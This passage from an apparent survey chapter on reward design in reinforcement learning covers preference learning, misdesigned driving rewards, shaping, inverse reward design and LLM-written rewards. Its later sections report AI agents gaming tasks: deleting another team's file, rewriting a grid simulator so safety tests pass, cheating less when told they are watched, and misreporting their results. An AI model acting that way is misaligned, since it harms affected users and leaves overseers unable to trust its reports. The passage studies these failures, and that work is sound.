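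Removing the separate reward model saves work but doesn't avoid the problem with cycles, because DPO still relies on the reward hypothesis. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Given the 70% cycle, the best fit makes the three implied rewards equal, so A, B and C keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference policy. If the original model produced A nine times as often as B, it still will, whatever people said. Dong and colleagues extend their lower limit to DPO and find the same pattern in their experiments with both methods.

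However, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with making training much simpler and more stable. Rafailov and colleagues found that it did at least as well as the three-stage method at controlling the tone of a text, summarising and answering single questions, with models of up to six billion parameters.

### A policy that no other policy beats

Nash learning from human feedback gives up the scalar. Munos and colleagues fit a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first, so it can represent a cycle. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

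$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi').$$

No other policy beats π\* more than half the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that such a policy is also known as a von Neumann winner.

For the 70% cycle, suppose the policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against an opponent that always answers A, it wins with probability

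$$0.5a + 0.3b + 0.7c = 0.5 + 0.2(c - b),$$

which is at least 0.5 only if c ≥ b. In the same way, an opponent that always answers B requires a ≥ c, and one that always answers C requires b ≥ a. All three conditions hold only if a = b = c = 1/3. This policy wins exactly half the time against any opponent, while a policy that always answers A loses to C 70% of the time.

Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture respects differences between people. In one of their examples, 30% of people prefer B to A, 35% prefer A to C and 35% prefer C to B, and each group is indifferent about the other two comparisons. A policy that maximises a fitted reward always answers A. If the first group grows to 36% and the other two shrink to 32% each, the policy always answers B. The Nash solution only moves from 35% A, 35% B and 30% C to 32% A, 32% B and 36% C.

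People may not want the mixture. Each user still gets one answer, and a random choice among three contested pieces of medical advice is hard to defend to the patient. Recording who is asking seems better where possible. No fixed reward can single out the even mixture, just as none can single out playing rock, paper and scissors equally often. Training therefore uses the probability of beating the current opponent's answer as the reward, which changes as the opponent changes.

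The two approaches can disagree even when the preferences contain no cycle. Munos and colleagues consider three answers with rewards of 0, ln 9 and ln 2, where the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and require the policy to give the first answer twice as often as the second. A policy that mixes only the first two answers in that proportion has an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. Yet the third answer beats the mixture with probability 50/99. The approaches disagree because average reward depends on the size of each win, whereas Nash learning uses only how often a policy wins. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy can have a similar effect to this artificial-looking requirement.

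Evidence on how well Nash learning works in practice is limited. In the 2023 experiments, a large language model compared summaries written by differently trained models. The best Nash version beat the RLHF version 60% of the time. A version trained only against copies of itself won 49% of the time, and one trained only against the original model won 15%. Munos and colleagues say these figures aren't meant to show which approach is better, since the approaches relied on different learned models and nobody had tuned the settings carefully.

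*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple version of training a model against itself converges with high probability, but also finds that the process may be unstable. To address this, the paper uses the proximal point method, which limits how far each round of training can move the policy, and reports results from applying it to language models. The 2026 experiments by Dong and colleagues cover RLHF and DPO, but not Nash learning. How much a developer would gain by switching to Nash learning depends on how common strong cycles are among the answers that people actually compare, which probably varies by the kind of question.

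### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to specifying goals by preferences at all, whether or not the preferences are reduced to a scalar reward. They argue that preferences don't capture the rich content of human values, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values are incommensurable. Someone may prefer an answer because it is kinder, more accurate or merely more flattering, and the comparison doesn't record the reason. They propose that an AI system should, instead of aiming to satisfy preferences, follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

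One reply is that the judgements collected through comparisons needn't be about what people like. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a short description of each task, and Knox and colleagues taught people what each event was worth in dollars before they compared anything. In both studies, people mostly applied a standard that someone else had set. A developer could also ask people which of two answers a conscientious doctor would give, and fit a reward to their choices.

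This reply rebuts the claim that comparisons can only measure liking. But it also implies that the instructions given to evaluators are part of the goal, and the fitted reward doesn't show who wrote those instructions or whether anyone affected agreed to them. The reply also doesn't solve the problem of incommensurable values. If two answers meet a standard in different ways, one by being more candid and the other by being kinder, an honest evaluator may judge that neither is better, and the method needs a way to use that judgment instead of discarding it.

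## Wrong rewards and their repair with people in the loop

Even when a goal has a suitable reward, the designer may write down a different one. This is easy to check in driving, because almost everyone would agree that a car should stay parked rather than set out and crash. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tested whether published rewards rank staying parked above crashing.

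"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" closely examines ten of the 19 papers it collected on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. Only one of the ten fully described its task, so the missing details had to be requested from the researchers. For nine of the ten, it was possible to calculate the undiscounted return of a car that never leaves its parking space and of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed had the higher return.

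It is easy to set the penalty for a crash too low. If a car earns 1 per kilometre and loses 3 for a crash, crashing halfway through a 10-kilometre trip has a return of 2, while staying parked has a return of 0. Raising the penalty to 95 makes that crash worse than staying parked, but driving still has the higher return for any car that averages more than 95 kilometres between crashes. Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even distance for all nine rewards. Under every one, driving beats staying parked even for a car that crashes more often than the roughly estimated rate for drunk 16- or 17-year-old Americans. Under the most cautious reward, driving is better at up to 2,000 times that rate. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply. These rewards come from research papers, so they don't show what carmakers use.

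One defence of small penalties is that a large one may teach an agent that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper size as the driving improves. Both methods still require the designer to state the proper penalty, which these papers had not done.

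At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded particular ways of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. In one paper, the researchers noticed that their cars took poor lines because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

Knox and colleagues turned their tests into a list of eight checks. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, but noted that some of the checks are impractical by hand, since nobody can go through every traffic situation to see whether the reward encourages something bad there.

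### Tuning a reward until it works

Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They chose weights, trained the car, watched it drive and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 92% of 24 experts had designed their latest reward this way, and then studied the effects of the practice.

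The study used a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. A reward function here consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

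Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such rewards, ten times each, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. When γ went from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Part of this difference is unsurprising, since γ helps determine which behaviour is optimal. But the learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the agent's estimates, doesn't affect what is optimal, and changing it gave a correlation of only 0.11.

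They also gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 made the right behaviour optimal when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 also did so when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the participants had written a reward for the wrong task.

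Many participants had also fitted the reward to their own algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One dropped a reward that led to about 138,000 hunger-free steps over a training run and submitted one that led to about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

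The 53% is the more worrying figure, because a reward for the wrong task is a mistake whichever algorithm one uses. By contrast, participants had little reason to care how their rewards performed with other algorithms, since they knew that the researchers would judge each reward together with the algorithm its designer had chosen, and that the best ten would earn a $10 bonus.

The usual cause was that people scored how good each situation was and forgot that rewards add up. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and −1 for being both. These rewards rank the situations sensibly, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever. Each step there earns at least 0.3, while on a nine-step walk to the food the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty, which drops its reward to −1. Of the experts,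 83% reasoned this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Almost all of them (97%) added rewards for intermediate progress, although every available algorithm could learn the game without these. Similarly, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 10 of 11 people who tuned a reward for a lunar-landing game chose one given often rather than rarely.

### Hints that leave the goal alone

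Designers who want to speed up learning don't have to risk changing the task. The hint that safely favours winning material in chess is an example of potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and others introduced in 1999. Each state s has a potential Φ(s), and the hint is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted hints add up to

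$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the run ends in a state with Φ = 0, the first term on the right is 0. If the run never ends, that term approaches 0 as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In both cases, only −Φ(s₀) remains, whatever the agent does. The same calculation works from any other state, so an action that was best there before the edit is still best afterwards.

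An ordinary bonus lacks this protection. Suppose a robot at A must pass through B to reach a door, where the run ends. Reaching the door gives a reward of 3, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. To encourage progress, the designer either adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the door or uses potentials of 1 at A, 2 at B and 0 at the door.

| Behaviour | No hint | Bonus of 1 per step forward | Potential-based hint |
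|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the door | 2.70 | 4.60 | 1.70 |
| Go back and forth between A and B forever | 0 | 5.26 | −1.00 |

With the ordinary bonus, the robot does best by never reaching the door, because each step forward earns 1 and each step back loses nothing. With the potential-based hint, a step forward earns 0.8 and a step back loses 1.1. Since Φ(A) = 1, the hint lowers both returns by exactly 1, so the gap between them is still 2.70.

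The same method would have helped the experts in the hunger game. If Φ is 1 when the agent isn't thirsty and 0 when it is, the agent gets extra reward once when it quenches its thirst and loses it when it becomes thirsty again, but gets nothing extra for standing at the water.

This edit is a repair for slow learning only. If the original reward ranks a crash above staying parked, so will the shaped one.

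### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward, the one in use, through behaviour the designer doesn't want. The robot that steps back and forth for its bonus is a typical case. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it blames the agent for correctly maximising a flawed score.

Language-model agents now game their stated targets in ordinary office and programming tasks. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, running each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed the task in 62.8% of scenarios and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This met the stated target, which didn't mention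 other teams.

The wide gap suggests that developers can do a lot about the problem. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that, on five sets of agent tasks, violations generally became more common from one model release to the next until GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. Asking agents for honest work achieves less. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and 57.1% of the judgements on agents' final solutions found reward hacking. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

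### The argument that a fixed proxy ends in catastrophe

Most known cases of reward hacking have done little harm, and the designer could usually fix the reward afterwards. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that this will change as agents become more capable. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. This raises the proxy reward while making a huge blackout more likely.

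Their theorem concerns how much a designer would have to tell the agent to prevent every failure of this sort in advance. It rests on five main assumptions:

- The designer fixes the proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment, and the reward depends only on outcomes.
- The agent then knows the environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- Maximising a reward unrelated to the goal would turn out far worse than acting at random. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world.
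- What the agent is able to bring about is statistically independent of what the designer values.
- The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other.

Let V be the lowest acceptable average value, on a scale where maximising an unrelated reward achieves about q, which is close to 0. Let p be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest. If the agent's average result is at least V, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true goal:

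$$\frac{1}{p}\left[V \log_2\frac{V}{q} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-q}\right].$$

The factor 1/p is easiest to understand if we sort all outcomes into 1/p groups and suppose that only one group will turn out to be possible, but the designer doesn't know which. The agent will bring about whatever the proxy ranks highest in that group, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in nearly every group. Since the designer can't learn anything about one outcome from another, they have to supply the information for each group separately.

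With V = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p = 10⁻⁹, the bound is about 4 billion bits. A human comparison of two outcomes gives at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the figure for the coding agent is far larger, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes.

The fifth assumption is the weakest, because people's goals have a great deal of structure. A goal as short as "keep the lights on" determines the value of a great many outcomes. To allow for this, Marklund and colleagues prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known clusters and all outcomes in a cluster have the same value. The bound then depends on the chance of reaching a cluster instead of a single outcome. They argue that this chance is about as small, but their argument assumes that if one outcome in a cluster is possible, all of them are. A capable agent can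 nearly always reach a broad cluster such as "the grid works normally", which would make 1/p close to 1. The theorem shows how bad things could get if values were close to patternless, but it does not establish how much pattern real goals have.

They also show that weaker optimisation can be safer. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then for any positive amount of information, some combination of proxy and limit on optimisation lets the agent do better than an uninformed policy. Developers already apply such limits when they stop training early or penalise a language model for moving away from its starting point. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right limit, and a limit also reduces what the agent can achieve.

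The other remedy they propose is to drop the first assumption and keep updating the reward as people see what the agent does.

### Design as a loop

Designers usually write or learn a reward, train an agent on it, inspect the behaviour, revise the reward and repeat. Mathewson describes how Sony's researchers did this for an agent in the racing game Gran Turismo. At first they rewarded progress around the track. When the opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect the reward for progress without risking a collision, so the researchers added a reward for passing.

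That change corrected the goal, because the researchers wanted the agent to win. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when watching the agent teaches designers something about what they want, or when designers use it to adjust a hint that they keep separate from the true reward. They object to changing the definition of the task until a particular algorithm does well on it.

Researchers have developed several versions of the loop:

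| Version | Starting reward | Training | Inspection | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | A person writes one for familiar situations | The agent plans for all the goals that would explain it | A person checks behaviour in new situations | The person writes another reward, and a program updates the likely goals |
| Reward modelling | A program fits one to human judgements | The agent maximises the fitted reward | People judge the agent's latest behaviour | The program refits the reward |
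| Language-model design | A language model writes several as code | A separate agent trains on each | A test score, another model or a person judges the results | The language model rewrites the best code |

A better first draft of the reward function should need fewer rounds of repair. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) have the designer list objectives and keep asking why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both become "minimise time". The designer then picks measurable quantities, and a program finds their weights by showing pairs of made-up trips and recording which trip in each pair is judged better. Each answer rules out a large part of the remaining possible weights, so the number of comparisons grows little faster than the number of quantities.

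Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that no answer can contradict an earlier one. But if someone gives one wrong answer, the program permanently rules out the right weights, and because later answers can't contradict the wrong one, they can't reveal the mistake.

### The written reward as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed inverse reward design in 2017. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of the designer's true goal. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind, and works out which goals would explain that choice.

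Suppose a designer writes a reward of −1 per step for a delivery robot, whatever the ground is like. The robot may meet gravel, where a step really does cost 1, or ice, where a step costs either 1 or 10 because the robot might fall. Before it considers the written reward, the robot gives each possibility a probability of 50%. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{written reward}) \propto P(\text{goal}) \times P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{goal}).$$

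A common choice is to make the last factor proportional to e^(βG), where G is the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the designer's test park, and β measures how carefully the designer chooses. Let β be 0.1, and suppose the only other reward the designer might have written is −1 for gravel and −10 for ice.

If the test park has no ice, both rewards lead to the same behaviour there, so the designer is equally likely to write either one. Suppose instead that the test park offers a choice between four steps of ice and ten of gravel. The written reward leads the robot to cross the ice, for a true return of −4 if ice is harmless and −40 if it isn't. The alternative reward leads it to take the gravel, for a return of −10. A designer who knew that ice was dangerous would almost certainly have written the alternative.

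| True cost of a step on ice | Before | After, if the test park had no ice | After, if the test park had ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 93% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 7% |

The robot then faces the same choice in a new park. If the test park had no ice, the expected cost of an icy step is 5.5, so crossing costs 22 and the robot takes the gravel. If the test park had ice, the expected cost is about 1.6 per step, so crossing costs about 6.5 and the robot goes over the ice. The written reward is the same in both cases, but it provides evidence about the cost of ice only if the test park had ice.

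Booth and colleagues regard their study as support for this approach, because many of their experts' rewards were right in easy layouts and wrong in hard ones. The approach's weakness is that it depends on the list of possible goals and the probability given to each. If the robot had started with only a 10% chance that ice was dangerous, the expected penalty for crossing would have been 7.6, and it would have crossed even with no evidence about ice. If nobody had thought to treat ice as different from gravel, the robot would have had no uncertainty about ice.

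In later work, people and programs work out the reward together. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has people write a separate reward for each environment instead of one that works in all of them, and a program combines these rewards as evidence about a single goal. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program also proposes new environments where the current reward might fail. In its study, 14 robotics experts revised rewards for a simplified driving task over four rounds. The study had no true reward for comparison, so the researchers counted seven kinds of violation, including collisions, leaving the road and stopping.

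### Feedback throughout training

In the method behind the backflip, people keep judging an agent while it trains. In 2018 Jan Leike and others turned this method into a general research programme called reward modelling. For tasks too hard for people to judge alone, they proposed that people get help from assistants trained in the same way on easier tasks. Reward models then became a standard part of chatbot training, as the previous section described.

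Even a very accurate reward model needs this continued feedback. Suppose an agent can take 1,000 actions, and a reward model is right about 999 of them, all worth between 0 and 1. It gives the last one a reward of 10 when its true value is 0. The average error over randomly chosen actions is only 0.01, but an agent that maximises the fitted reward will take the worthless action every time. Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They prove that a low enough expected error guarantees a good policy in the worst case, but a designer who sees a low error can't assume it is low enough.

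If people judge the new behaviour, refitting the reward to their judgments corrects the mistake. This was the remedy for the Pong agent that kept the ball in play forever.

Demonstrations can drive a similar loop without further human judgement. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model uses examples of expert behaviour to write reward code that gives high values to the expert's states and low values to others. An agent trains on the best version of the code, and GRACE adds the agent's behaviour to the examples of non-expert behaviour. The language model then revises the code to distinguish expert from non-expert behaviour.

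On four simulated robots, agents trained on code from one open model reached 83% to 98% of the return of agents trained on the true reward. Each task took about 2,000 calls to a language model. The program penalizes everything the agent does, which is reasonable while the agent is worse than the expert, but it might also penalize a better method that the expert never showed.

### Reward code from language models

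Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and others presented in 2024, popularized having language models write rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of this process on a task in which a robot arm must press a button. The language model reads the task description and writes eight rewards as short programs, and a separate policy trains on each for a million steps. The best policy pressed the button 89% of the time and the worst never did. Eureka then keeps the best reward, tells the language model how each part of that reward changed during training, and asks for a revision. Text2Reward, from the same period, let people comment on the behaviour in ordinary words.

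Many variants followed, each with its own tests. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* puts 14 methods into one framework, compares six of them with equal amounts of training and tests 30 design choices separately. Only four choices clearly helped, all simple, such as summarising the feedback for the language model. Later rounds of revision also helped less than early ones, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the revisions mainly adjusted the weights. A short search over simple choices, starting from one existing method, produced the two best methods in the comparison.

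The best methods still didn't reliably produce the behaviour people wanted. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and judged whether each had done its task and whether it had done so naturally. For robot arms on a table, their judgements of success correlated with the official score at 0.78. The correlation was 0.36 for robots assisting patients and 0.26 for humanoid robots. Of 67 humanoid policies, nine reached at least 75% of the official score for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers could get a comparable score by programming a robot to hop backwards or rock in place. In one simulation, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

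The correlations are rough because there were only two raters, both involved in the research. The hopping robot is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's rating. The language models had improved their rewards as measured by a score that was itself a flawed proxy, and a better search then makes the problem worse.

A reward can also be useful at one stage of training and harmful at another. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares candidate rewards by copying a partly trained agent, training each copy briefly on a different reward and measuring how well each copy does the real task. These comparisons are unreliable early in training, because a weak agent rarely reaches the situations where the rewards differ.

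A simulated robot learning to open a cabinet reached a final success score of 0.163 when it had a short warm-up on a reward for partial progress and then switched to the reward for the actual task. It reached 0.022 when it trained on the task reward throughout. These scores are averages of eight runs that varied a lot, and Wu and colleagues found no warm-up schedule that worked best for every set of rewards. When they tried to smooth the switch with potential-based shaping, using the old value estimates as Φ, the score fell to 0.036. The theorem about shaping concerns which policies are optimal and does not guarantee that the agent will find one.

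These studies measure human effort in different ways, so they don't show which method saves the most work. An expert in the hunger game had an hour and was wrong about half the time, even though the game needed only four numbers. The backflip in the previous section took 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. When a language model designs the reward, people may do nothing between describing the task and looking at the finished policy. Most of the work is then computation, such as the 40 full training runs per search in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. But the force on the patient's arm would not have shown up in a video, so people may have to spend the time they save on writing the reward checking the result.

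### Where the loop fails

People can only correct a fault that they notice. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a vision-language model scored videos in which the camera angle hid the part that mattered, and nobody noticed until people watched the videos. A judge with consistent blind spots will miss the same fault in every round.

Agents may also behave better when they know that someone is checking. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

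Fable 5.2 had also described some of its solutions with numbers slightly different from those in its code, so peralice at first thought the grader's warnings were false alarms. Peralice spent a few days on the work and calls it very tentative, and the comparison covers one environment. If the result holds up, a designer who inspects only labelled tests will see about a fifth of the cheating.

Repairing a reward with people in the loop also requires that mistakes be reversible. Suppose a delivery robot does something disastrous on one trip in 10,000. A designer who watches 1,000 trips has less than a 10% chance of seeing it happen, while a fleet that makes a million trips will do it about 100 times. The designer can revise the reward after a few crushed parcels, but if the disaster is a blackout or a death, the revision comes too late for the people already harmed. A simulator lets the designer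 make such mistakes safely if it includes the situation that causes them and the agent can't rewrite the simulator.

Finally, revision can't fix the reward if no available reward can express the goal. Alice, who wanted flower beds of two different colours, could adjust her four numbers forever, and each repair would bring back some fault. To her, this would look just like a run of ordinary mistakes. In a small, known environment, she can use the linear program described earlier to find out that she should add memory to the state instead. In a large one, the clearest sign of the problem may be that she is repeating earlier corrections.
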